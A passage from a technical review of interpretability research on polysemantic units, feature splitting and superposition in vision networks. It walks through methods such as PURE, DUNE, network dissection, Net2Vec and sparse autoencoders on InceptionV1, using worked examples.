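| Contributions, dog image | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Upstream activations, car image | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Contributions, car image | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The two images can be told apart by the earlier units' contributions, but not by the mixed unit's activation, which is 7 for both. Only the edge unit contributes in both cases, and the cosine between the two lists of contributions is about 0.04.

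*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) made early use of this idea on a unit in a convolutional network that responded strongly to both terriers and metal cylinders. The researchers produced a separate subcircuit for each response by removing connections from the network in two ways, one to preserve the response to terriers and the other to preserve the response to cylinders.

### Sorting images by their inputs

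In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) automated the search for separate inputs to units in the second-to-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most. They estimated each upstream unit's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the downstream unit's activation with respect to that upstream activation. In the four-input example, this gives exactly the contributions in the table.

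They then grouped the 100 lists of contributions with k-means, a clustering algorithm that needs the number of groups in advance, and usually chose two groups. Each group defines a "virtual" unit without changing the network. A new image belongs to the virtual unit whose average contributions are closest to its own.

Some of the resulting groups have little in common. One unit in ResNet-50 responds to printed letters and to orcas, and another to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard in hot dogs. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well the groups were separated, comparing the parts of the images that affected the unit. Grouping by contributions separated the images better than an earlier method that groups them by the activations of the unit's whole layer. Those activations reflect everything in the image, including things that have no effect on the unit. For example, a boat or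 an airplane in the scene should not matter for a unit that detects vegetation on the horizon.

Most of the 2,048 units in the ResNet-50 layer did not look like mixtures. Only a few hundred showed a large improvement in CLIP similarity when the researchers divided each unit's images into two groups. This is a rough estimate, because there is no natural cut-off and the measure depends on which images CLIP represents as similar.

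Unit 271 responds to toy windmills and to dogs' ears, apparently because both contain triangular shapes. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, but the contributions from earlier layers are similar for both. Examining those contributions can therefore reveal a shared property that is easy to miss in the images, and keep a unit from being wrongly called polysemantic.

### Splitting a channel inside the network

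A virtual unit is only a way of sorting images, so researchers cannot easily run feature visualization on it or switch it off. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) instead rewired a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet so that each part of a mixed channel in the last convolutional layer became a separate channel.

They began with channels that mattered for at least two image classes. A channel mattered for a class if it accounted for more than 3 percent of the attribution to that class's output in at least 75 percent of the class's training images. For each such class, they computed a relevance vector, which lists how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to the selected channel, averaged over the class's images. If the cosine between two classes' vectors was below 0.5, they called the channel polysemantic for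 that pair of classes.

Channel 1660 matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". The cosine between its relevance vectors for the two classes is 0.47, just below the threshold, so the two sets of inputs still overlap considerably.

To split a channel, Hesse and colleagues made three copies of it. From the first they removed the connections that mainly served the second class, and from the second those that mainly served the first class. Both copies keep any connections that serve neither class in particular, so adding them together would count these connections twice. The third copy contains only the shared connections, and the network subtracts it. In the dog-and-car example, the copies would have these weights:

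- dog channel: 2, 1, 0, 1
- car channel: 0, 0, 3, 1
- shared channel, subtracted: 0, 0, 0, 1

The total is 2, 1, 3, 1, as before. For the dog image, the copies produce 7, 1 and 1, and 7 + 1 − 1 equals the original activation of 7.

Hesse and colleagues did this for every pair below the threshold and compared the new channels with the originals on validation images. On images of the first class, the first new channel averaged 114 percent of the original activation and the second averaged −9 percent. On images of the second class, the figures were −21 and 125 percent. The shared channel was close to zero in both cases. For channel 1660, feature visualization produced a clearer clock and a clearer cauliflower, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock image.

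The split also holds on new photographs in the validation images, but several choices favoured a clean result. The researchers picked the thresholds by hand and kept only pairs whose inputs already differed. They also tuned how uneven a connection's relevance must be before they remove it from one copy, choosing the value that maximized the separation on training images. They left out images in which the original channel mattered little. The figures measure how well the method works on suitable channels, but they don't measure how common such channels are.

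### Splitting without class labels

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for class labels and for a fixed number of parts. The name stands for "disentangling units with no error", where "no error" means that the parts of each unit always add up to its original activation. The method works on linear layers, including those in the MLPs of vision transformers.

For each unit $u$, they collect the image positions or tokens with the highest activations. In their main experiment they took 400,000 tokens per unit out of roughly 2.5 million, which includes far weaker responses than the top 100 images do. For each token they compute the contribution vector

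$$c = W_u \odot q$$

where $q$ is the activation vector of the previous layer, $W_u$ holds the unit's incoming weights and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. They scale every $c$ to length one, so that the next step compares which upstream units contributed and ignores how strong the total was.

They then cluster the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds densely packed groups and can leave ambiguous points out. HDBSCAN determines the number of groups itself, and if it finds only one, the unit stays whole. The average of each group, again scaled to length one, represents one concept.

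In the example, the dog group's average is (0.87, 0.44, 0, 0.22) and the car group's is (0, 0, 0.99, 0.16). The method uses these averages to divide the original weights. A concept receives the whole weight from an upstream unit if its entry for that unit, multiplied by a margin between 0 and 1, is larger than the other concept's entry. Otherwise the two concepts share the weight equally. With a margin of 0.5, the fur and snout weights go to the dog part and the wheel weight goes to the car part. The edge weight is shared because half of 0.22 is less than 0.16.

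| | Fur | Snout | Wheel | Edge | Activation, dog image | Activation, car image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog part | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Car part | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

When a unit has more than two concepts, several of them can share a weight. The method also divides the bias among the parts. For each unit, it tries 20 values of the margin and keeps the one that makes each part respond most selectively to its own group.

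### How the parts compare with SAE atoms

Bağcı and colleagues tested the method mainly on DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. They split each of the 768 outputs of its last MLP layer into about eight parts and compared the parts with the atoms of sparse autoencoders with the same expansion factor.

They used three measures of monosemanticity. The C-Score is the average similarity among a unit's top 100 images, measured with DINOv2's own activation vectors. SIM@1 tests whether a single concept can predict a unit's activation on new images, including weak activations. For the third measure, three vision-language models compared pairs of top-image sets for coherence, and each method's score was the share of comparisons it won. To measure faithfulness, they put each method's reconstruction back into the network and recorded the network's ImageNet accuracy and the explained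 variance. All figures are percentages.

| Method | C-Score | SIM@1 | Comparisons won | Accuracy | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 42.8 | 84.3 | 100 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 50.6 | 30.0 | 52.7 | 82.1 | 89.2 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 55.8 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 57.2 |
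| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 66.9 | 84.3 | 100 |

DUNE has the highest C-Score and SIM@1, though its lead over the Archetypal SAE on SIM@1 is small. The judges preferred Semi-NMF, a matrix factorization that reconstructs the activations much less accurately.

DUNE gets perfect faithfulness scores because its parts add up to the original weights. Any division that does this would get the same scores, even a random one. The scores are also not directly comparable with the SAE scores, because an SAE has to reconstruct each vector from a few active atoms, while DUNE can use all of its parts at once, with codes that are dense and partly negative.

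As a control, Bağcı and colleagues assigned the weights to random groups. The C-Score was then 35.7 and SIM@1 was 13.4, close to the values for the original units. Having more units is therefore not enough to explain the improvement, and the patterns in the contributions carry information about what activates each unit.

DUNE's advantage over SAEs varies between models. On the larger DINOv2-L, DUNE had the highest C-Score but a lower SIM@1 than all four SAEs. On ConvNeXtV2-Base, the only convolutional network in the study, splitting raised the C-Score from 9.9 to 32.7 but barely changed SIM@1, from 18.2 to 18.5, while the SAEs scored between 19.1 and 33.0. The top images for each part became more alike, but a single concept predicted the part's overall activity hardly any better than before.

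An intervention experiment gives more direct evidence that the parts affect what a model does. Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. For each of 2,955 pairs of an image and an object in it, they found the parts that pushed the model towards answering that the object was present. Zeroing all of these parts removed the object from 69 percent of the descriptions and kept 56 percent of the other objects mentioned. At the same setting, zeroing the original units removed the object only 19 percent of the time. The parts therefore give more control over particular objects than whole units do, but the loss of 44 percent of the other objects shows that they are far from specific to one object.

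### What a clean split proves

A clean split shows that a unit combines inputs that the previous layer keeps at least partly separate, but those inputs may still be related. In another InceptionV1 circuit, also described by Olah and colleagues, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads over three layers, along separate pathways that inhibit each other. It then combines them in units that respond to dog heads facing either way. A method that groups images by their upstream contributions could split such a unit neatly into left and right, even though it represents a single feature, a dog's head.

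*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) reports that neurons in the small language model GPT-2 also often have several distinct but related behaviours. A person still has to judge whether these groups of behaviours are unrelated, as they do when looking at the images that activate a unit most.

The methods can also miss a mixture that began one layer earlier. If a unit's main input is a dog-and-car unit in the previous layer, that input dominates the contributions for both dogs and cars, so the methods may not split the later unit at all.

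The number of parts also doesn't measure the number of features in a layer. Dreyer and colleagues chose the number of groups in advance, and Hesse and colleagues always split a channel between two classes. DUNE finds the number of groups automatically, but the result depends on its settings. For the same layer of DINOv2-B/14, Bağcı and colleagues obtained an average of about 4, 8 or 11 parts per unit by changing the number of tokens collected and the minimum cluster size. They adjusted these settings to match the expansion factors of the SAEs. In the setting with about 4 parts, 673 of the 768 units split. DUNE also handles each unit separately, so it can count the same concept many times if it finds it in many units.

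The mixed units in DINOv2 are also weaker evidence of superposition than mixed units in a layer with a privileged basis, because the 768 outputs that Bağcı and colleagues split feed into the residual stream.

The parts may also distinguish images that the layer itself does not. DUNE computes the parts from the previous layer, which has 3,072 units in this case, and adds them together before passing anything on. Suppose the unit in the example has an activation of 13. If the image contains both the dog and the car, each part is 6.5. If it contains only a dog, with fur and snout activations twice as high, the dog part is 12.5 and the car part is 0.5. The next layer receives 13 from this unit in both cases and has to use other units to tell them apart. Evidence of superposition has to come from the layer's own activation vector, which an SAE uses but a split by inputs does not.

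## Features spread across several channels

If a feature is distributed over several units, as in claim (b), some weighted combination of units should track it more closely than any single unit does. Researchers have tested this in convolutional networks by comparing units with other directions in the same layer. An early comparison with random directions suggested that single units have no special role.

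### Random directions and single units

A unit's activation is the dot product of the activation vector with one of the axes. A researcher can examine any other direction by taking the dot product with it and looking at the images that give the highest values. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this for AlexNet and for networks trained on handwritten digits. Judging by eye, they found the top images for random directions just as easy to interpret as those for units. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in its individual axes.

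In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion with an automatic test. They assembled Broden, a set of more than 60,000 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they marked the 0.5 percent of image positions with the highest activation and measured the overlap with each concept, using the IoU score that Mu and Andreas later used for their formulas. They counted a unit as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. A layer's result was the number of different concepts its units detected.

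The test was applied to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. A random rotation of the layer then replaced its 256 axes with 256 other directions, also at right angles to each other, and the number of detected concepts fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

The rotation removes no information, because the next layer could undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, checked that a network can learn to use rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9 percent with the original activations and 51.7 percent with rotated ones. They also repeated the rotation test ten times on each of two other AlexNets, and the number of detected concepts fell in both.

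The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of a direction's range. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the few images with the highest values. The top 0.5 percent of positions in Broden is a much larger sample, roughly 50,000 positions for a layer with a 13-by-13 grid. Suppose a direction puts equal weight on four units that detect heads, wheels, grass and bricks. If the head unit sometimes reaches an activation of 20 and the others never exceed 8, the top images will all show heads. Wheels, grass and bricks will appear further down the ranking, so the overlap with the label "head" will be poor. In a real example from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for one direction in a rotated layer consistently showed heads, but the direction's score over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for heads.

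The 80 percent figure is based on the number of distinct concepts, not the number of interpretable directions. If many of the rotated directions matched the same common concept, such as sky, the count would fall even though each direction still had a match. The count also misses concepts that Broden has no label for. Even so, a drop this large would be hard to explain if the axes were arbitrary.

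### The role of the ReLU

A privileged basis would explain why units do better than random directions. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation by changing the nonlinearity. They first showed that an invertible linear change to a ReLU's input produces a linear change to its output only if it reorders the units, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both, which rules out general rotations.

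They then repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units, as it had in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, rotation made no difference. In a ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity at that point, rotation increased the number. These results fit the explanation well, although the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, so rotation had fewer to remove.

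The axes of independently trained networks also match to some extent. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small convolutional network to the later layers of another trained from different random weights. When the connecting layer could apply any linear map, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy dropped by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. Many channels therefore have a rough counterpart in the other network. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) also reports that the axes of different image networks line up better than chance. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that the axes of language models line up better than they would under a random rotation, but less well than under the best possible alignment.

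Individual units may be easier to interpret than random directions but harder to interpret than carefully chosen ones. This pattern would appear if training aligned some features with single units and spread others over several.

### Concepts that need several channels

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how much a combination of channels improves on the best single channel, mostly in AlexNet and using the Broden labels. For each of 682 concepts with pixel labels, they learned one weight per channel. Their detector predicted whether the concept was present at a position from the summed weights of the channels that were strongly active there. A second detector, for 1,189 concepts, predicted whether a concept appeared anywhere in an image.

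The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single channel on new images.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the concept | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Detect it anywhere in the image | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

The combination did worse at detection in conv5 for 133 concepts, and 103 of them had at most 20 positive training examples, too few to fit 256 weights reliably. In the other task, many of the concepts it did worse on were very small objects.

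Fong and Vedaldi tested how many channels a concept needs by keeping only the channels with the largest weights and training again. In conv5, they located materials and object parts best with 8 channels, objects with 16 and colours with 128. Detection stopped improving at about 50 channels for most kinds of concept and at about 15 for scenes.

Single channels also missed many instances of the concept they matched best. The best channel for "dog" often had no strong activation anywhere in a picture of a dog, and such pictures do not appear among a channel's top images. Fong and Vedaldi then looked at pictures from across the range of non-zero overlap scores. The learned combination of channels usefully marked the dog's location in most of them, even near the bottom of the range, whereas the best single channel did so only at higher scores.

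These results show that human concepts are spread over several channels, which is not quite claim (b). If a network had separate units for snouts, fur and legs, the best dog detector would still be a weighted sum of several units, even though each of the network's features had its own unit. Colours are better evidence because "red" has no obvious parts, and for some colours, combinations of channels outperformed single channels by a factor of up to four.

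Fong and Vedaldi also found channels that served many concepts. About 15 percent of the channels in conv1 were the best single channel for 20 or more of the 682 concepts. Some sharing is unavoidable because conv1 has only 64 channels, or one for every 10.7 concepts. Concepts that share a channel can also be closely related. Channel 66 in conv5 helps detect sheep, cows and horses, and seems to respond to the torso of a grazing animal.

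The study found 682 concept directions in a layer with 256 channels, but this does not establish claim (c) as well, because the directions for related concepts overlap heavily. The cosine between "dog" and "cat" is 0.81, and between "wheel" and "bicycle" it is 0.86. Much of the difference between such concepts may come from different proportions of a smaller set of shared features. Fong and Vedaldi also trained each detector separately and did not require it to reach a particular accuracy, as claim (c) would.

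### Directions found by clustering

Net2Vec can only find directions for concepts on a list. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for directions without using labels. They needed an automatic way to compare them with units, so they defined an interpretability index. For a direction $u$, it is the average similarity between pairs of the five images $x_1, \dots, x_5$ with the highest values:

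$$\text{II}(u) = \operatorname{mean}_{j,k}\ \text{sim}(x_j, x_k)$$

The similarity measure was usually LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in another trained network. Klindt and colleagues checked it against the human answers that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected. Agreement was moderate for early layers, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. It was weaker for later layers, so they concentrated on an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

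This layer has 256 units, so averaging each channel over all positions gave one vector of 256 numbers per image. Klindt and colleagues grouped these vectors with k-means and used the centre of each group as a direction. These directions had a higher index than the units and than directions from principal component analysis, several related methods and a small sparse autoencoder. Using 128, 256 or 512 groups made no difference.

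The advantage also appeared with 128 groups, half the number of units, so it does not depend on having more directions than units.

K-means also has a built-in advantage on this index. Each cluster centre is the average of a group of similar activation vectors. If the layer gives similar-looking images similar vectors, the images that score highest on a centre will tend to look alike, whether or not the network represents anything along that direction.

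As a control, Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on an untrained network with random weights, and the cluster directions were already more interpretable than the units. Such a network has not learned any features, so the gap alone cannot be evidence of learned features in superposition. Training did change the kind of similarity involved. Before training, the directions best predicted an image's colour, and afterwards they were better at predicting its class.

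They also asked whether combining just two units could help. For units $a$ and $b$, they added the two activations, after putting them on the same scale, and calculated

$$\text{Synergy}(a, b) = \text{II}(a + b) - \max[\text{II}(a), \text{II}(b)]$$

Positive synergy means that the sum is more interpretable than either unit alone. Synergy was negative for most pairs, as one would expect if units usually represent different things, but positive for a good fraction. Pairs with correlated activations tended to have slightly higher synergy.

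If claim (b) is right, two units that share a feature should have positive values. But 256 units form 32,640 pairs, and the index for each pair is based on five images, so some pairs will score well by chance. Klindt and colleagues also report that the units with the lowest index gain the most from a partner, and suggest that pairing dilutes units that are already interpretable. This pattern is partly due to the formula, which subtracts the unit's own index and so leaves an interpretable unit less room to improve.

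The same clustering method also found directions more interpretable than single neurons in recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects.

### Asking people to compare units with learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested the comparison with human participants in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. According to the revised version of March 2026, they recruited 481 people for three online experiments, and 392 of them completed the task and passed the attention checks.

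The task was similar to the one used by Zimmermann and colleagues, with strongly activating images on the right and contrasting ones on the left. Participants again chose between two new images, this time by looking for the visual pattern shared by the images on the right. Each person did 40 trials, either all with units or all with learned directions.

The researchers tested 80 units in ResNet-50 and 80 in VGG16, an older convolutional network with no skip connections between its layers. To find a matching direction for each unit, they:

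1. took the 300 images that activated the unit most strongly;
2. collected the activations of the unit's whole layer on these images;
3. learned a dictionary of ten atoms from those activations;
4. chose the atom that was most often the strongest of the ten.

Colin and colleagues built the dictionary with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of atoms with no negative weights. They preferred it to a sparse autoencoder because activations after a ReLU are never negative, while an autoencoder's atoms can point in directions that such activations cannot take.

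In the first experiment, the contrasting images had very low activations. Participants could sometimes exploit this without seeing any pattern. If all the images on the left showed monkeys, for example, they could rule out the new image with a monkey in it. To control for semantic category in the other two experiments, the researchers searched the weakly activating images for ones with the same ImageNet labels as the images on the right. If there were none, they looked for images from the nearest broader category. This worked for all but one unit, which they left out.

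| Network | Control for category | Correct with atoms (%) | Correct with units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 83.5 | 78.8 |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 85.1 | 76.2 |
| VGG16 | yes | 81.5 | 77.1 |

Participants did significantly better with atoms in every experiment. In ResNet-50, the advantage grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points when the researchers controlled for category, so category clues do not explain it. However, the researchers say that the control only partly worked and that participants could still have solved some trials by category.

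The advantage was larger in deeper layers. Accuracy with atoms rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38. Accuracy with units rose much less, and its correlations with depth, 0.09 and 0.24, were not significant after correction for multiple tests. This pattern is consistent with deeper layers containing more mixed units, as Olah and colleagues reported for InceptionV1.

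Colin and colleagues also compared how sensitive the networks' outputs were to small changes along the atoms and along the units. The two did not differ significantly in ResNet-50, and the atoms had slightly more influence in VGG16. So although the atoms were easier to recognize, this was not merely because they described something the network ignored.

The matching procedure favours the atoms in two ways. First, the chosen atom represents the most common pattern among a unit's own top images. If a unit responds to dog heads facing either way, an atom for left-facing heads would have more uniform images, so higher accuracy does not show whether a unit is polysemantic or multifaceted. Second, the researchers ranked images for the atom only within a set of 2,900 that they had chosen for the unit, out of 50,000 validation images. The atom may also respond to quite different images outside this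 set, which participants would never have seen.

The study still gives better evidence than an automatic similarity index, because people had to recognize the pattern and apply it to a new image. It did not include an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from training.

### Measuring how far a direction is spread

Participants did about equally well on ResNet-50 and VGG16 with units, but better on ResNet-50 with atoms. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet-50, which would make its units a poor guide to its features. To support this explanation, they used the Hoyer index to measure how closely the atoms align with single units.

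For an atom $d$ in a layer with $p$ units, the index is

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

Here $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is the length of the vector. The ratio $\lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2$ is smallest when all the weight is on one unit and largest when the weight is spread evenly. With four units, $\sqrt{p}$ is 2 and the denominator is 1, so the index is 2 minus the ratio.

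| Atom | Sum of weights | Length | Ratio | Hoyer index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0.586 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The average index was 0.40 for the atoms in ResNet-50 and 0.45 for those in VGG16, a small but statistically significant difference. Both values mean that the atoms are spread across many channels. In a layer with 512 channels, an atom with equal weights on 195 of them would have an index of 0.40, and one with equal weights on 166 would have 0.45. The atoms are still closer to the axes than random directions are, which have an index of about 0.21 in 512 dimensions. This agrees with the rotation tests, in which the axes were better than random directions.

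### Does a lower index mean more superposition?

Colin and colleagues reason that a network with more features than units has to spread its features over several units, so atoms that are less aligned with the axes suggest more superposition. They word this cautiously and call the index a proxy. Weak alignment can also have causes other than superposition.

Rotation is the simplest way to spread features across channels without superposition. When the two orthogonal features from the earlier example are turned 45 degrees from the axes, each has equal weight on both units. Their Hoyer index is then 0, the lowest possible value, although they are not in superposition. A high index doesn't rule out superposition either. Two features that point in opposite directions along one unit's axis are in superposition, but each has an index of 1.

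Batch normalization could produce this kind of difference between the two networks. It rescales each unit's activations during training so that they have a similar mean and spread. ResNet-50 uses it, but the standard VGG16 does not. When Bau and colleagues added it to AlexNet, accuracy barely changed, from 50.0 to 50.5 percent, but the units detected significantly fewer concepts. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. ResNet-50's atoms could therefore be less aligned than VGG16's even if ResNet-50 doesn't represent more features.

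The atoms may also be combinations of features, because NMF has only ten atoms to account for all of a layer's activations on 300 images. If those images show dogs, and the layer has separate units for fur, snouts and ears, NMF can put all three features into one atom. That atom's index would be low even though each feature had its own unit.

Ten atoms cannot show that a layer with hundreds of channels represents more features than it has dimensions, and neither can a dictionary with as many atoms as there are units. Other work has found more interpretable directions without exceeding the number of units. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) describes a search for the rotation that makes a layer easiest to interpret. In several convolutional networks, the rotated axes, which were all orthogonal, scored better than the units. Dey and colleagues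 (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that the principal components of AlexNet's activations, which are also orthogonal, were significantly more interpretable than its units. A well-chosen rotation can make a layer easier to interpret, although a random one makes it harder, and neither result requires superposition.

Klindt and colleagues requested 512 clusters in a layer with 256 units, and the directions were as interpretable as before. But k-means returns as many centres as the researcher requests, and the index scores each centre separately. Two of the 512 centres could represent neighbouring shades of one colour without lowering either centre's score.

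Bau and colleagues instead varied the number of units. They replaced AlexNet's final layers with a simpler output stage and widened the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. Its units then detected many more concepts, while accuracy stayed within half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. This would happen if each unit in the narrow layer had represented several features and the wider layer had enough units to separate them. It would also happen if the wider layer had learned features that the narrow one lacked. The levelling off could reflect the limits of Broden's labels just as easily as a limit on the number of features.

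## Sparse autoencoders on convolutional networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), unlike the ten-atom dictionaries of Colin and colleagues, can have several times as many atoms as a layer has channels, so it could find more features than channels. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network's first five layers. Other researchers had already inspected the units in these layers by hand and sorted many into families, such as curve detectors and colour-contrast detectors, so Gorton could compare the SAE atoms with known units.

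### How Gorton trained the SAEs

Gorton sampled ten grid positions from each ImageNet training image and trained on the shuffled activation vectors for about 500 passes, or 5 billion vectors. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce small activations, so to save computing time, Gorton chose positions with probability proportional to the size of their activation vector. This biases the dictionary towards strong activations, so it could lack an atom for a feature that appears mostly at weakly active positions.

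The expansion factor was 2 in the first layer, 4 in the second and third, and 8 in the last two, mixed3a and mixed3b. For those two layers, Gorton initially used only some of the channels. The SAE for mixed3b covered 96 of the layer's 480 channels and had 768 atoms.

To interpret an atom, Gorton divided its activation range into ten equal intervals and looked at random images from each, not only at the images that activated it most strongly. Gorton also used feature visualization to help identify what caused the atom to respond.

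Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents its results as examples. Gorton suspects they reflect a general trend but does not defend this systematically. The paper reports no count of interpretable atoms, and no L0 or explained variance for the dictionaries.

### Atoms with no matching unit

In each of the five layers, Gorton shows an atom that is easy to interpret even though its most heavily weighted unit is not. For example, atom 196 in the second layer (conv2d1/f/196 in Gorton's notation) detects a gradient in brightness. Its largest weight is on unit 44 in the same layer (conv2d1/n/44), which the earlier catalogue had left uncategorized.

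Unit 44 contributes to various atoms. Some respond to brightness gradients at different orientations, some to contrasts between colours, and some to edges at a particular angle, regardless of which side is darker. The unit looked uninterpretable because it helps represent all of these.

Other units were already fairly easy to interpret, and the SAE divided them more finely. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries between objects, with a preference for fur on one side. The SAE appears to separate it into an atom for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur, both at the same orientation. The two atoms are closely related, so this split is weaker evidence of a polysemantic unit than the split of unit 44.

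Both examples support claim (b), that single features are distributed over several units. One missing control is an SAE trained on a copy of InceptionV1 with random weights. Without it, it is unclear how much of the atoms' advantage over units comes from InceptionV1's training, because the cluster directions of Klindt and colleagues outperformed units even in an untrained network.

### The missing curve detectors

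Curve detectors are the best-studied units in InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten of them in layer mixed3b. Each responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation, and colour, brightness and texture have little effect on its response.

Photographs rarely contain clean curves, so Cammarata and colleagues drew their own, varying the orientation and radius, and recorded how each unit responded. The best drawings activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. When they plotted the responses of all ten units around a circle of orientations, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They suggested that "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two orientations, help fill these gaps.

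Gorton repeated the test with drawn curves on the atoms. Some closely matched known curve units. Others, the "missing" detectors of the paper's title, responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps, where no single unit did. Drawn curves provide a more demanding test than photographs because the experimenter controls the orientation and can predict where a missing detector should respond.

The new atoms show that the layer carries information about curves in the gaps and that a simple decoder can read it out, but not that each orientation is a separate feature. Suppose one unit prefers curves at 30 degrees and another prefers curves at 60 degrees. A curve at 45 degrees activates both moderately, so an atom with equal weight on both can respond most strongly at 45 degrees. Such an atom need not represent a separate feature, because it could be a blend of the two units' directions. Some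 evidence suggests that the curve atoms form one continuous family. If so, counting them separately would exaggerate the number of features.

Some atoms are rotated copies of each other, and *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) introduces a method for grouping them automatically. A group crosscoder is a variant of an SAE that uses the activation vector for an image to predict the vectors for 32 versions of that image, made by rotating it in 16 steps with and without a mirror flip. Each atom therefore has 32 blocks of weights, one for each version, and rotating a feature corresponds to rearranging its blocks. Two atoms belong to the same family if some rearrangement of one atom's blocks makes it similar to the other.

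In mixed3b, this produced clusters that largely matched the families researchers had proposed by hand. The blocks also distinguished kinds of symmetry. A curve atom matched itself only after a full turn, while a line atom also matched itself after half a turn. An ordinary SAE on the same layer gave less distinct families. However, Gorton compared the ordinary atoms by plain cosine similarity, which treats rotated copies as different, so the clearer families are partly a result of the two methods measuring similarity differently.

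### Splitting a double-curve unit

The double-curve units are natural candidates for a mixture of two features. Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations, which Gorton calls left and right. Of the three atoms with the largest weights on it, one detects left curves, one detects right curves, and one detects both, as the unit does.

Gorton suspected that the third atom, the double-curve one, was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the highest activation of the double-curve atom fell, while those of the left and right atoms increased. A higher penalty normally shrinks all activations, which could explain the fall but not the increases. The SAE was moving activity from the double-curve atom to the left and right atoms.

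A small example shows why the penalty would do this. Suppose a left curve activates unit 359 at 3 and a second unit at 4, while a right curve activates unit 359 at 3 and a third unit at 4. The activation vectors are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4). There are two ways to reconstruct the left curve exactly:

- An atom for unit 359 alone, at strength 3, plus an atom for the second unit, at strength 4. The strengths add up to 7.
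- A single atom that points along (3, 4, 0), at strength 5.

The penalty is proportional to the sum of the strengths, so the second option incurs a smaller penalty, and this difference matters more as the penalty is weighted more heavily. The double-curve atom then has little left to represent. The split is possible because the other units distinguish the two orientations, even though unit 359 does not.

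The two directions in the example have a cosine of 0.36, so a simple readout of one would include some interference from the other, but the example has only two features in three dimensions. Gorton's result is likewise good evidence for claims (a) and (b), that the unit is mixed and the features are distributed, and it fits claim (d). It does not establish claim (c), because Gorton's examples cover only a few atoms, far fewer than the layer has channels.

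### Features spread across branches

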